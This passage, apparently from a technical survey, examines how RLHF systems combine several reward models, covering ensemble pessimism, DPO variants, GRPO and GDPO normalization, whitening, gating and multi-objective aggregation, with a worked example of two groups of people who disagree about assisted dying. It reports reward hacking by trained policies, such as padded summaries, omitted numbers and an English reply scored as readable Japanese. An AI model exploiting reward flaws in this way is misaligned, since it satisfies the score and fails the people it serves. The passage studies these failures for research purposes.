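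One sample answer shows a kind of error that these rules left in place. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single head named Seattle-Tacoma and then repeated over and over that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty was much less repetitive, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. (It is about 14 miles south.)

### Errors that every head shares

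The heads in that experiment all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much this shared starting point matters, using data labelled by people rather than by a gold model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text in each run. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

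The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data like the training data, which hid a good deal of uncertainty. They often disagreed when the researchers used them to select responses. In one test, each of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post. Two reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary 43% of the time, and two from different runs did so 26% of the time.

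The researchers then built ensembles of five heads, either from different pretraining runs or from different fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model. A larger reward model judged the summaries. With the largest heads and the mean rule, the summary that the ensemble scored highest out of 64 beat the starting policy's summary on 90.0% of prompts when the pretraining differed and 87.3% when only the fine-tuning did. A single head reached 85.3%. The table gives the results for ensembles with different pretraining runs.

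| Rule | 220M-parameter heads | 770M-parameter heads | 3B-parameter heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Median | 71.5% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 84.1% | 88.3% |
| Single head | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |

The choice of rule made less difference than using an ensemble. The minimum and the standard-deviation penalty did slightly better than the mean with the smallest heads and slightly worse with the larger ones. On a dialogue task, the mean did best at every size. The case for pessimistic rules is therefore weaker here than in Coste and colleagues' experiment.

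Even the more diverse ensembles failed in some ways. About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data were lists, compared with about 50% of those from a policy trained on the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Training for factual consistency produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer chances to be wrong. The ensemble didn't prevent these changes because all five heads scored them as improvements.

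A little algebra shows why no choice among these rules would have helped. Write each head's score as

r_k(y) = r*(y) + b(y) + e_k(y),

where r* is the true reward, b is the error common to all heads and e_k is the error peculiar to head k. The variance across heads depends only on the e_k. If these are small for a padded summary, the mean, the median, the minimum and the variance penalty all give it roughly r* + b. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the policy far from the training data, to places where every head extrapolates in the same wrong direction. The heads can then agree closely and all be wrong.

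Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. If the heads are independent draws whose errors average out to zero, the gap between the results of training on the mean of n heads and training on the true reward shrinks like 1/√n. If the heads share a bias, training approaches the result for the biased reward, however many heads there are. But the constant multiplying 1/√n can be as large as nearly five billion in their worst case, for rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1.

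### Newer forms of pessimism

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that Coste and colleagues' three rules are closely related. Imagine an adversary who can shift weight toward the heads with low scores, but pays c times the KL divergence from the original weights. The worst the adversary can do is to reduce a response's score to

R = −c log[(1/K) Σ exp(−r_k / c)].

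R approaches the mean as c grows, because the penalty for shifting weight becomes too large, and approaches the minimum as c approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, R is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2c. For simplicity, the researchers set c equal to the KL coefficient β, which gives λ = 1/(2β) without tuning.

The paper is theoretical, and it also gives reasons to be careful with the variance penalty. With five heads, the estimated variance typically has a relative error of about 71%. The penalty can push a response's score below the lowest score from any head, which cannot happen with the formula above. The penalty helps only if disagreement among the heads tracks their real uncertainty.

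Researchers have also applied ensembles to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the optimal policy, so a policy π implies the reward β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), up to a constant for each prompt. DPO can also overoptimize. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposed a pessimistic version called PEPO. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a lightweight copy of the policy on each. After correcting for the prompt constants, it gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these copies assigns it.

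To sample from the combined distribution, the system draws a response from one of the policies. It accepts the response with a probability that depends on how much less likely the response is under the other policies, and otherwise draws again. Sampling therefore takes longest on prompts where the policies disagree.

Barla and colleagues proved that PEPO can compete with any policy whose typical responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other responses badly. The proof treats prompts and responses as entries in a finite table, whereas a neural network generalizes between them. In their experiments, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and stabilized. PEPO's best win rate with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization. These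 tests used a faster, token-by-token approximation that the proof doesn't cover. Two or three policies were enough, and adding more eventually hurt performance because each one then learned from less data.

Other researchers have tried to avoid ensembles, partly because several large reward models use a lot of memory. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) estimate uncertainty from one reward model by comparing its internal representation of a response with those of the training responses. In their method, an adversary must choose one pessimistic reward function for the whole policy instead of a different one for each response. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately.

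Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, look for unfamiliar responses directly. They model the text in the reward model's training data and check whether a response contains any token that this text model rules out at that point. Their reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of response pairs without such tokens but on only 58.1% of pairs with them, which is not much better than guessing. Their training method gives the lowest possible value to tokens outside the data and is meant to leave the values of other tokens unchanged. This approach could catch errors that all the heads in an ensemble share, because it doesn't rely on the heads disagreeing.

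*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training, which keeps the policy closer to the reference, increased reward hacking when reasoning models later trained online.

### When the heads stand for people

Ensemble methods treat disagreement as a sign of error, and Coste and colleagues built that assumption into their experiment by flipping labels to imitate human disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* goes further by discounting rewards on which its three simulated annotators disagree, even though they differ partly in how they interpret the goal. But in *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues' study of real annotators, outright errors contributed to only a minority of the disagreements.

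The assisted-dying example shows what goes wrong. Response A has rewards of 1 and 0 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. B has the same variance, and C has none. The variance penalty gives A a score of 0.6 − 0.24λ and C a score of 0.45. If λ is above 0.15/0.24 = 0.625, C has the highest score, although it is nobody's favorite. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, training leads to these policies:

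| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 53% | 7% | 39% |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 28% | 4% | 68% |
| Minimum | 1% | 1% | 98% |

Under the minimum, each group's average reward is 0.45, slightly less than the 0.48 that the untrained reference policy gives it.

If the columns come from training runs, caution about A makes sense because training searches through a great many responses. Those with the highest mean scores will disproportionately be ones that some head scores too high, so a high mean with wide disagreement is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. A isn't a bad bet in itself, since its expected value is higher than C's if it has a 60% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0.

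If the columns come from groups of people, there is no such error to correct. Group 1 really does value A at 1 and group 2 values it at 0, so more data would not bring the numbers together. C may still be a good answer, since a developer who cares most about the worst-off group has a reason to choose it. But that is a judgment about fairness, and a penalty for estimation error is a poor way to make it.

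The variance penalty can even favor a response that every group likes less. Suppose a fourth response, D, has a reward of 0.5 from group 1 and 1.5 from group 2. Both groups prefer D to C. But D's mean is 0.9 and its variance is 0.24, so any λ above 1.875 ranks C higher. Such a λ is plausible, since Hahami and colleagues' default would be 5 at β = 0.1. Ranking by the minimum reward avoids this mistake, because D's lowest reward is 0.5 and C's is 0.45.

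Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version of their formula, c log[(1/K) Σ exp(r_k / c)]. They reject it as a defense against reward hacking because it raises the score of a response when the heads disagree. When the heads represent groups of people, with the groups' weights in place of 1/K and c = β = 0.1, training on it in the assisted-dying example produces exactly the 60/40 mixture of the two groups' own policies. That mixture almost never gives C, whereas training on the original formula, which differs only in two signs, produces a policy that almost always does.

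If PEPO's members were the two groups' policies from the example, it would accept about one draw in 240, and 98% of the accepted responses would be C. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model might say "I do not know" when sampling takes too long, since disagreement could indicate a risk of hallucination. On assisted dying, that reply would be misleading, because both groups have clear views.

A developer can run into this problem without fitting a head for each group. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, heads that differed only in their seeds disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy. Comparisons from a divided population also contain contradictory labels, and without data on who made each choice, a reward model can't easily separate these from noise. A variance penalty might therefore lower the scores of contested answers even when every head was trained on the same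 pooled data. Dai and colleagues' method wouldn't penalize A merely because people disagree about it, as long as the training data contained similar answers.

### Telling error from difference of values

The most direct test is to ask the same person twice. If a 60–40 split comes from near-indifference, a person who judges the pair twice will give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas if it comes from two firm camps, everyone will repeat their answer.

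Repeated judgments cost money, and people may remember their earlier answers. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since someone with a false belief about what a proposed law says may make the same mistake every time.

If a developer has records of who made each choice, it can also test whether an apparent gap between groups is noise. It can fit several heads to each group's comparisons, using different seeds or different halves of the data, and compare the spread within groups to the gap between them. If heads for one age band differ from each other as much as they differ from heads for another, the gap may be noise. More data should reduce the spread within a group, while a real difference in values should remain. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that heads built on the same pretrained model can agree closely and share the same error, which limits what this test can establish.

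Without such records, a developer can try to predict disagreement from the text of the responses. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to output a mean and a variance for each response, using every annotator's label and the strength of each preference. They tested whether the models could identify pairs of responses on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random pair of this kind as more divisive than a random other pair. Guessing scores 0.5.

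When a small gap between the two rewards was taken as the sign of disagreement, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 at detecting disagreement. The new models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted which response people preferred just as well as ordinary ones. A model that predicted the full distribution of ratings scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These improvements are real but too small for a developer to rely on when deciding, prompt by prompt, whether to penalize disagreement.

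The models also predict that people will disagree but not why, and the reasons are hard to identify even by reading the responses. When three of the researchers assigned causes to 50 divisive pairs from each dataset, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Developers can still use predicted disagreement to find prompts that need review. The researchers used their full-distribution model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how divisive the responses were likely to be, and then read the top 50. In 42% of these, the responses differed over whether to comply or refuse, and another 16% of the prompts were ambiguous. A developer could exempt such cases from the variance penalty, or at least decide deliberately what the policy should do.

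A developer with group labels can treat the two kinds of disagreement separately by fitting a small ensemble to each group and penalizing only the spread within each ensemble. Suppose group 1's three heads give A scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and group 2's give it −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The variance within each group is about 0.007, so the penalty barely affects A. If the developer pooled all six heads into one ensemble, the variance would be about 0.26, nearly all of it from real disagreement between the groups.

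## How weights, scales and normalization decide whose reward counts

Every calculation so far has assumed that a point in the assisted-dying table means the same to both groups. Fitting reward models to comparisons does not guarantee this. A developer may set weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but each head's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary and on how the training algorithm rescales them.

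### What a head's scale measures

Comparisons leave the zero point of a head's scores arbitrary. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the zero point can even differ from prompt to prompt.

The data determine the size of the gaps between responses, but the gaps depend on how consistently people choose as well as how much they care. Suppose group k values responses at u_k, and its raters prefer y to y′ with probability σ((u_k(y) − u_k(y′)) / s_k), where s_k is larger if they are hurried or confused. The reward model learns only the ratio u_k / s_k, because only that ratio affects its predictions. Giving the group's head a weight of w_k therefore gives u_k a weight of w_k / s_k. If group 2's raters become twice as noisy, s_2 doubles and the group loses half its influence.

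In an example from Wang and colleagues, raters prefer one good response to a reference response 99% of the time and another good response 99.9% of the time. The two responses' scores differ by 2.3, so at β = 1 training multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10. If the reference was already good, a person would barely notice the difference between the two responses.

The spread of a reward model's scores also depends on how long training lasts. If the model ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up its scores always reduces the loss further.

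Giving noisy heads less influence can make sense when the heads represent criteria. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues found that safety rules whose ratings had higher entropy (roughly, were more spread out) tended to be worse at identifying the response people preferred. But when the heads represent people, a group could lose influence because its raters were badly paid or instructed.

### Doubling one group's scores

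Suppose group 2's scores all double. A now has rewards of 1 and 0, B has 0 and 2, and C has 0.45 and 0.9. The blended scores are 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.63 for C, so the top score moves from A to B. Multiplying group 2's scores by any factor above 1.5 puts B first. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, the trained policy now gives B 76% of the time, up from 10%, and A 10% of the time, down from 74%. In terms of the original scores, the weights are now 43% for group 1 and 57% for group 2.

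Group 2 still ranks the responses in the same order, but under the Bradley–Terry model, its raters choose B over A 88% of the time, up from 73%. They may now feel more strongly about assisted dying, or the developer may have given them clearer instructions.

Other rules for combining the scores are sensitive to different changes. In the table below, the weighted product is r_1^0.6 × r_2^0.4, and the majority vote gives each group votes in proportion to its weight.

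| Rule | Choice with original scores | After adding 0.5 to group 2's scores | After doubling group 2's scores | Changes to one group's scores that can alter the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | A | A | B | Rescaling |
| Weighted product | C | A | C | Shifting |
| Minimum | C | A | C | Both |
| Majority vote | A | A | A | Neither |

Adding a constant to one group's scores changes every response's mean by the same amount, so the response with the highest mean stays the same. Multiplying the group's scores by a positive constant changes every product by the same factor, so the response with the highest product stays the same. Either change can alter which response has the highest minimum. Doubling doesn't do that here, only because A and B both have a lowest score of zero. If two responses have scores of (0.4, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.5), the second has the higher minimum, but after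 group 2's scores are halved, the first does. A vote depends only on each group's ranking, so neither change affects it, but it ignores any real difference in strength of feeling.

To average the groups' scores, a developer needs to put them in a common unit. Multiplying the scores instead requires a meaningful zero for each group, and taking the minimum requires both a common unit and meaningful zeros.

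Wang and colleagues propose a way to fix the zero point. They choose a reference response for each prompt and replace a head's score with

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

This is the log of the probability that a rater prefers y to the reference. Adding the transformed scores multiplies the probabilities, so if the judgments are independent, the total is the log of the probability that y beats the reference on every criterion. For example, a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness has the same total raw score as another that beats it 45% of the time on one criterion and 99% on the other. With the transformed scores, training at β = 1 favors the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

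The researchers used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness, and the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled responses as the reference for helpfulness. Policies trained on the transformed sum improved more than those trained on the raw sum at every KL penalty strength they tried. The transformed rewards still reflect how consistently people choose, although very high scores now add little.

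### What GRPO does to a sum of rewards

Developers often train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rescales the rewards again. Here a "group" is a set of responses to one prompt, not a set of people. For each prompt, training proceeds as follows:

1. The policy writes G responses.
2. The heads score each response, and the trainer adds up the weighted scores to get a total s_i for response i.
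3. The trainer subtracts the mean of the G totals from each total.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the totals.

The final number is the response's advantage:

A_i = (s_i − mean(s)) / std(s).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much information can be lost by normalizing the total reward. Suppose the policy writes two responses, and each response receives two rewards that can be 0 or 1. The two totals might be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. In all three cases, the normalized advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. When the other response scores 0, a response that satisfies both criteria therefore gets the same advantage as one that satisfies only one.

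The division also removes the remaining sign of disagreement in the blended reward. When the reward models disagree about A and B, the blended rewards for the two differ only slightly. But if the policy samples one A and one B, GRPO gives them advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 whatever the size of the gap, so a contested preference changes the policy as much as a strong unanimous one. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant called Dr. GRPO leave out the division, so a larger gap again produces larger advantages.

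Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't recover the separate rewards, however. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple on image captioning, gives a short proof. If every response except the first is held fixed, the mean and standard deviation of the totals vary only with the first response's total, s_1 = Σ w_k r_{1,k}. The first response's advantage therefore depends on its rewards only through s_1, so any two sets of rewards with the same weighted sum get the same advantage. The argument also works without the standard deviation.

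In the running example, response C gets a reward of 0.45 from each group, for a total of 0.45. A response worth 0.75 to group 1 and 0 to group 2 has the same total, so GRPO would treat it the same as C. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) illustrates the same problem with two responses with equal totals, one of which is acceptably helpful but dangerously harmful.

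A head with widely varying scores can also dominate the total. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculate the correlation between each reward and the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the number of responses is large, this correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two equally weighted rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second reward.

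The researchers saw this happen when they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy, and the other, which varied more, measured readability. GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned an English sentence instead of a Japanese one, and it scored 0.99 for readability.

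### Normalizing each reward first

The obvious remedy is to normalize each reward separately before adding them up:

A_i = Σ_k w_k (r_{i,k} − mean_k) / std_k,

where the mean and standard deviation for head k cover the responses to the same prompt. Ichihara and colleagues proposed this in September 2025, with equal weights, and proved that rescaling or shifting a reward doesn't change how the method orders responses. In the translation task, their Llama model kept a readability score of 0.69 and an accuracy score of 0.66. A language-model judge preferred its translations to the starting model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

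Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO) in January 2026. It uses the same per-reward normalization and then normalizes the weighted sum across the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow as the developer adds rewards. Before the batch normalization, totals of 0 and 1 in the two-response example still give advantages of ∓0.7071, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ∓1.4142.

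They compared GDPO with GRPO on several tasks:

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Average accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME math problems, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Responses over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME math problems, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Responses over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

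The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy on that task but never produced the correct format. On easier math benchmarks, the two methods often scored within a point of each other. With three rewards for programming tasks, GDPO solved about as many problems as GRPO, with fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

Later results are mixed. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that GDPO improved an image generator's faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5% and its human preference score by 3.5%, while training on either reward alone made the other worse. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards. GDPO's average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs and lessons, describes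 four GDPO variants, none of which beat a single reward that counted secondary criteria only for correct answers. One variant ran out of memory, so these results partly reflect the implementation.

GDPO also keeps less of the disagreement than its inventors, Liu and colleagues, suggest. In their example, three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each has a total of 1 and GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would yield nonzero advantages, but this is true only for each reward separately. The two rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights their normalized values cancel and the sum is still zero.

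GDPO replaces one weighted sum with another. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026) shows that, if the normalizing statistics are treated as constants, GDPO maximizes a sum of the raw rewards with weights w_k / σ_k(x), where σ_k(x) is the standard deviation of reward k among the responses to prompt x. The optimizer still treats two responses the same if they have the same sum under these new weights. With four responses and rewards that can only be 0 or 1, σ is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four responses get the same reward, so the weights hardly change. They can change a lot with continuous scores, which reward models for groups of people produce.

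Normalizing would undo the doubling in the running example and put A back in first place. That is the right result if group 2's scores doubled because its raters became more careful. If the group now cares twice as much, normalization erases that increase. It would also amplify the scores of an almost indifferent group, so that a preference of 0.01 points counted as much as a preference of one point.

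The weights also depend on which other responses the policy samples. Suppose it samples A, B, C and a fourth response that group 1 scores at 0.45 and group 2 strongly dislikes, scoring it at −4. The fourth response greatly increases the spread of group 2's scores, and dividing by that spread shrinks group 2's gap between A and B. Group 2's share of the effective weight on this prompt falls from 40% to about 11%, so its views on A and B have less influence.

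Even with normalized rewards, a lower weight may not reduce a reward's influence much. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct answers and another, much easier to earn, for staying within a length limit. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly increased only at 0.25.

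Some developers now publish the weights they use. Ye and colleagues normalized three rewards for image captions, then weighted precision at 0.1 and coverage and writing quality at 0.3 each, because this worked better in practice. Hu and colleagues gave 0.6 to passing all the tests, 0.3 to resembling a reference program, 0.25 to running without errors, 0.2 to speed and 0.05 to each of three basic checks. Such weights are training settings and may be a poor guide to how much anyone values the criteria. *DVAO* (2026) instead adjusts the weights during training according to the variance of the rewards.

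### When rewards move together

Suppose a developer fits one head for truthfulness and another for factual accuracy. The two will often agree, so a quality that both measure counts twice in the sum. Normalizing each head doesn't prevent this. If ρ_jk is the correlation between normalized rewards j and k, the covariance of reward k with the weighted sum is

w_k + Σ_{j≠k} w_j ρ_jk.

Hu and colleagues' method, CorrGRPO, addresses only part of the problem. It keeps GRPO's centered total but divides it by a number based on the correlations between rewards, so the reward with the largest scale doesn't dominate the divisor. In one of their examples, a single reward accounts for 91.1% of the variance that GRPO uses. All the responses to a prompt share the same divisor, so CorrGRPO changes the size of the update but not the relative weights of the rewards. The largest model's average coding score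 rose from 47.3% with GRPO to 51.5% with CorrGRPO.

WAS-PO, a method Olaleye and colleagues published in November 2026, changes the weights themselves. It estimates Σ, the matrix of correlations between rewards, and multiplies the normalized rewards by Σ^(−1/2) before adding them. This operation, called whitening, turns the rewards into uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the originals. The stated weights apply to those components, so variation that several rewards share no longer counts several times.

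Whitening has a strange side effect. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the weight on the second becomes negative whenever

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²).

In an experiment on grade-school math, the weights were 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for the requested format, which puts the threshold at 0.55. The format reward counted only when the answer was correct, so the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98 early in training. The share of answers earning the format reward fell from 67% to 13% while accuracy kept rising, as the policy learned to give correct answers in the wrong format.

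On tool calling with three rewards, WAS-PO got 3.8% more training reward than GDPO, and its reward was higher in all seven pairs of runs. Its accuracy on new prompts was slightly lower, at 0.438 against 0.446, but that difference could easily be chance. With four rewards, its accuracy was about 0.03 lower. The researchers don't recommend the method for improving accuracy on new prompts, and they say developers should merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them unwhitened.

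Another objection to whitening applies when the heads represent groups of people. Two heads that measure the same quality may count it twice by mistake, but it is not a mistake to count two groups that share an opinion. If the groups agreed almost completely, whitening could make training work against the smaller one. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this happens when the correlation between their rewards exceeds 0.92.

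### Gates and priorities

Some developers use one criterion to determine whether another counts, instead of trading them off against one another. In an early example, *Llama 2* replaced the helpfulness score with the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the response's safety score was below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. The rest would have kept their helpfulness scores unless their prompts were tagged.

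The rule also works properly only if the two heads share a scale. Suppose one response to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14, while another is perfectly safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.10. The rule uses these scores as the rewards, so training favors the unsafe response. After choosing a score, Meta converted it from a probability back to an unbounded scale and whitened it, which for a single score normally means shifting it to a mean of zero and rescaling it to unit variance. Meta whitened the scores to keep training stable and to balance the reward against the KL penalty. Because this happened after the rule had chosen between safety and helpfulness, it could not make the two scores comparable for that choice.

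Liu and colleagues gated the easy length reward, so a response earned it only if its answer was also correct. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* also recommends making every secondary reward depend on correctness. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) cite Microsoft's 2026 report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model, among other works, for gating.

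Yuan and colleagues object that a gate discards useful information because it gives short and long wrong answers the same score. But adding the rewards can reverse the developer's priorities. Suppose a wrong answer has a primary advantage of −0.5 for correctness and an auxiliary advantage of 2 for brevity, weighted by α = 0.5. The sum is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so training makes the wrong answer more likely.

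Their method, PAPO, released in October 2026, adds the two advantages in the usual way when they have the same sign. When the signs conflict, it uses

A = A_pri · [1 − tanh(α|A_aux| / |A_pri|)],

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The factor in brackets is always positive, so the auxiliary reward can weaken the primary advantage but never reverse it. In the example, the result is about −0.02 instead of 0.5. The method then normalizes these values again. This can change their signs, but a response that the primary reward favors still ranks above one that it disfavors.

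The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with correctness as the primary reward and length as the auxiliary one. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 59.9% with PAPO, 51.0% with GRPO and 50.9% with GDPO. The untrained model scored 53.4%, so GRPO and GDPO made it less accurate. PAPO also kept more answers within the length limit. Part of its lead in accuracy comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

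All of these methods change the training signal, but they still combine the separate rewards into one number per response. GDPO and WAS-PO finish with a weighted sum. PAPO does too when its two rewards agree, and otherwise it shrinks the primary advantage.

Many developers would defend ranking correctness above brevity, or safety above helpfulness, but ranking one group of people above another is much harder to defend. If group 1 were primary in the assisted-dying example and the policy sampled A, B and C, PAPO would rank A above the other two no matter how strongly group 2 objected.

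## Aggregating before or after averaging over responses

A developer could combine the heads' rewards for each response, or average each group's reward over all of the policy's responses and then combine the averages. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it can for other rules, and in the assisted-dying example it determines whether C is the best answer or one the policy should never give.

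Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains policies on several rewards at once, have studied both orders. Their terms also help explain what a weighted sum can and cannot select.

### Which trade-offs a policy can reach

A policy's reward vector lists its average reward from each head. The policy of always giving A has the vector (1, 0), always giving B has (0, 1), and always giving C has (0.45, 0.45). One policy dominates another if its average reward is at least as high from every head and higher from at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

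If the policy must always give the same answer, all three responses are on the Pareto front, because switching from C to A or B makes one group worse off. But C never has the highest weighted average. With a weight of w on group 1, A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.45, and either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) describes a similar case, in which weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal deterministic policies. If C were worth 0.55 to each group, it would score highest for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

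Random policies change this picture. A policy that gives A with probability p and B otherwise has the vector (p, 1 − p), which lies on the straight line between the vectors for A and B. Mixing any two policies in different proportions produces every point on the line between them, so the set of reachable vectors is convex, meaning that it has no dents. In the example, it is a triangle with A, B and C at the corners. A coin flip between A and B gives each group 0.5 and therefore dominates C. The front is now the edge from A to B, and C lies behind it. (At 0.55, C would stick out past that edge, and the front would run from A to C to B.)

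*Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that once random policies are allowed, the Pareto front is the set of policies that maximize some weighted sum. That set is usually infinite, but a developer only needs to store a convex coverage set, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines as a collection that contains a best policy for every choice of weights. In the example, "always A" and "always B" are enough, and mixing them produces the rest of the front. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that if a rule's score always rises when one objective improves and the others stay the same, the rule's best policy is a mix of at most K deterministic policies, where K is the number of objectives.

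Randomness is not always acceptable. The *Practical Guide* points out that patients would probably object if a doctor chose their medicines at random. Language models normally sample their words, so their answers vary, but a mix of A and B disappears if the developer makes the model always choose the most likely word.

### Ties along an edge

The coin flip maximizes the weighted sum with equal weights, but so do "always A", "always B" and every other mix of the two. Any unequal weights select one end of the edge, so no weights can single out a point between the ends. As the weight on group 1 passes 0.5, the best policy jumps from always giving B to always giving A. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, describe both problems and add that methods based on weighted sums tend to concentrate on the corners in practice.

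A KL penalty breaks the ties, so each choice of weights has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with the weights. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, a developer who wants a 60:40 ratio of A to B can get it with weights of about 0.52 and 0.48. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce A more than seven times as often as B. The right weights also depend on β. At β = 0.02, they are about 0.504 and 0.496, so a small error in a head's scale would spoil the ratio.

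The penalty also keeps the policy slightly below the Pareto front. At β = 0.1, the policy trained on the equal-weight blend gives each group an average reward of 0.488, less than the coin flip's 0.5, because it still produces C in nearly a quarter of its replies. Lowering β to 0.02 raises the average to 0.498 but makes the mix of replies much more sensitive to the weights.

### The same rule in two orders

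Let f be any rule that turns K rewards into one score, such as their mean, minimum or product. Per-response aggregation applies the rule to each response and then averages:

maximize E_π[f(r_1(y), …, r_K(y))].

Per-policy aggregation averages each head first and then applies the rule:

maximize f(E_π[r_1(y)], …, E_π[r_K(y)]).

These are known in the multi-objective literature as the expected scalarized return (ESR) and the scalarized expected return (SER). Without a KL penalty, they give the following results in the running example.

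| Rule | Best policy, per response | Best policy, per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean (0.6 and 0.4) | Always A | Always A |
| Minimum | Always C | 50% A, 50% B |
| Weighted product (0.6 and 0.4) | Always C | 60% A, 40% B |

Under the per-response minimum, A and B both score 0 because each is worthless to one of the groups, so any mix of them also scores 0. C scores 0.45. Under the per-policy minimum, choosing between A and B by coin flip scores 0.5, because each group gets the answer it wants half the time. This is higher than C's score, which is still 0.45.

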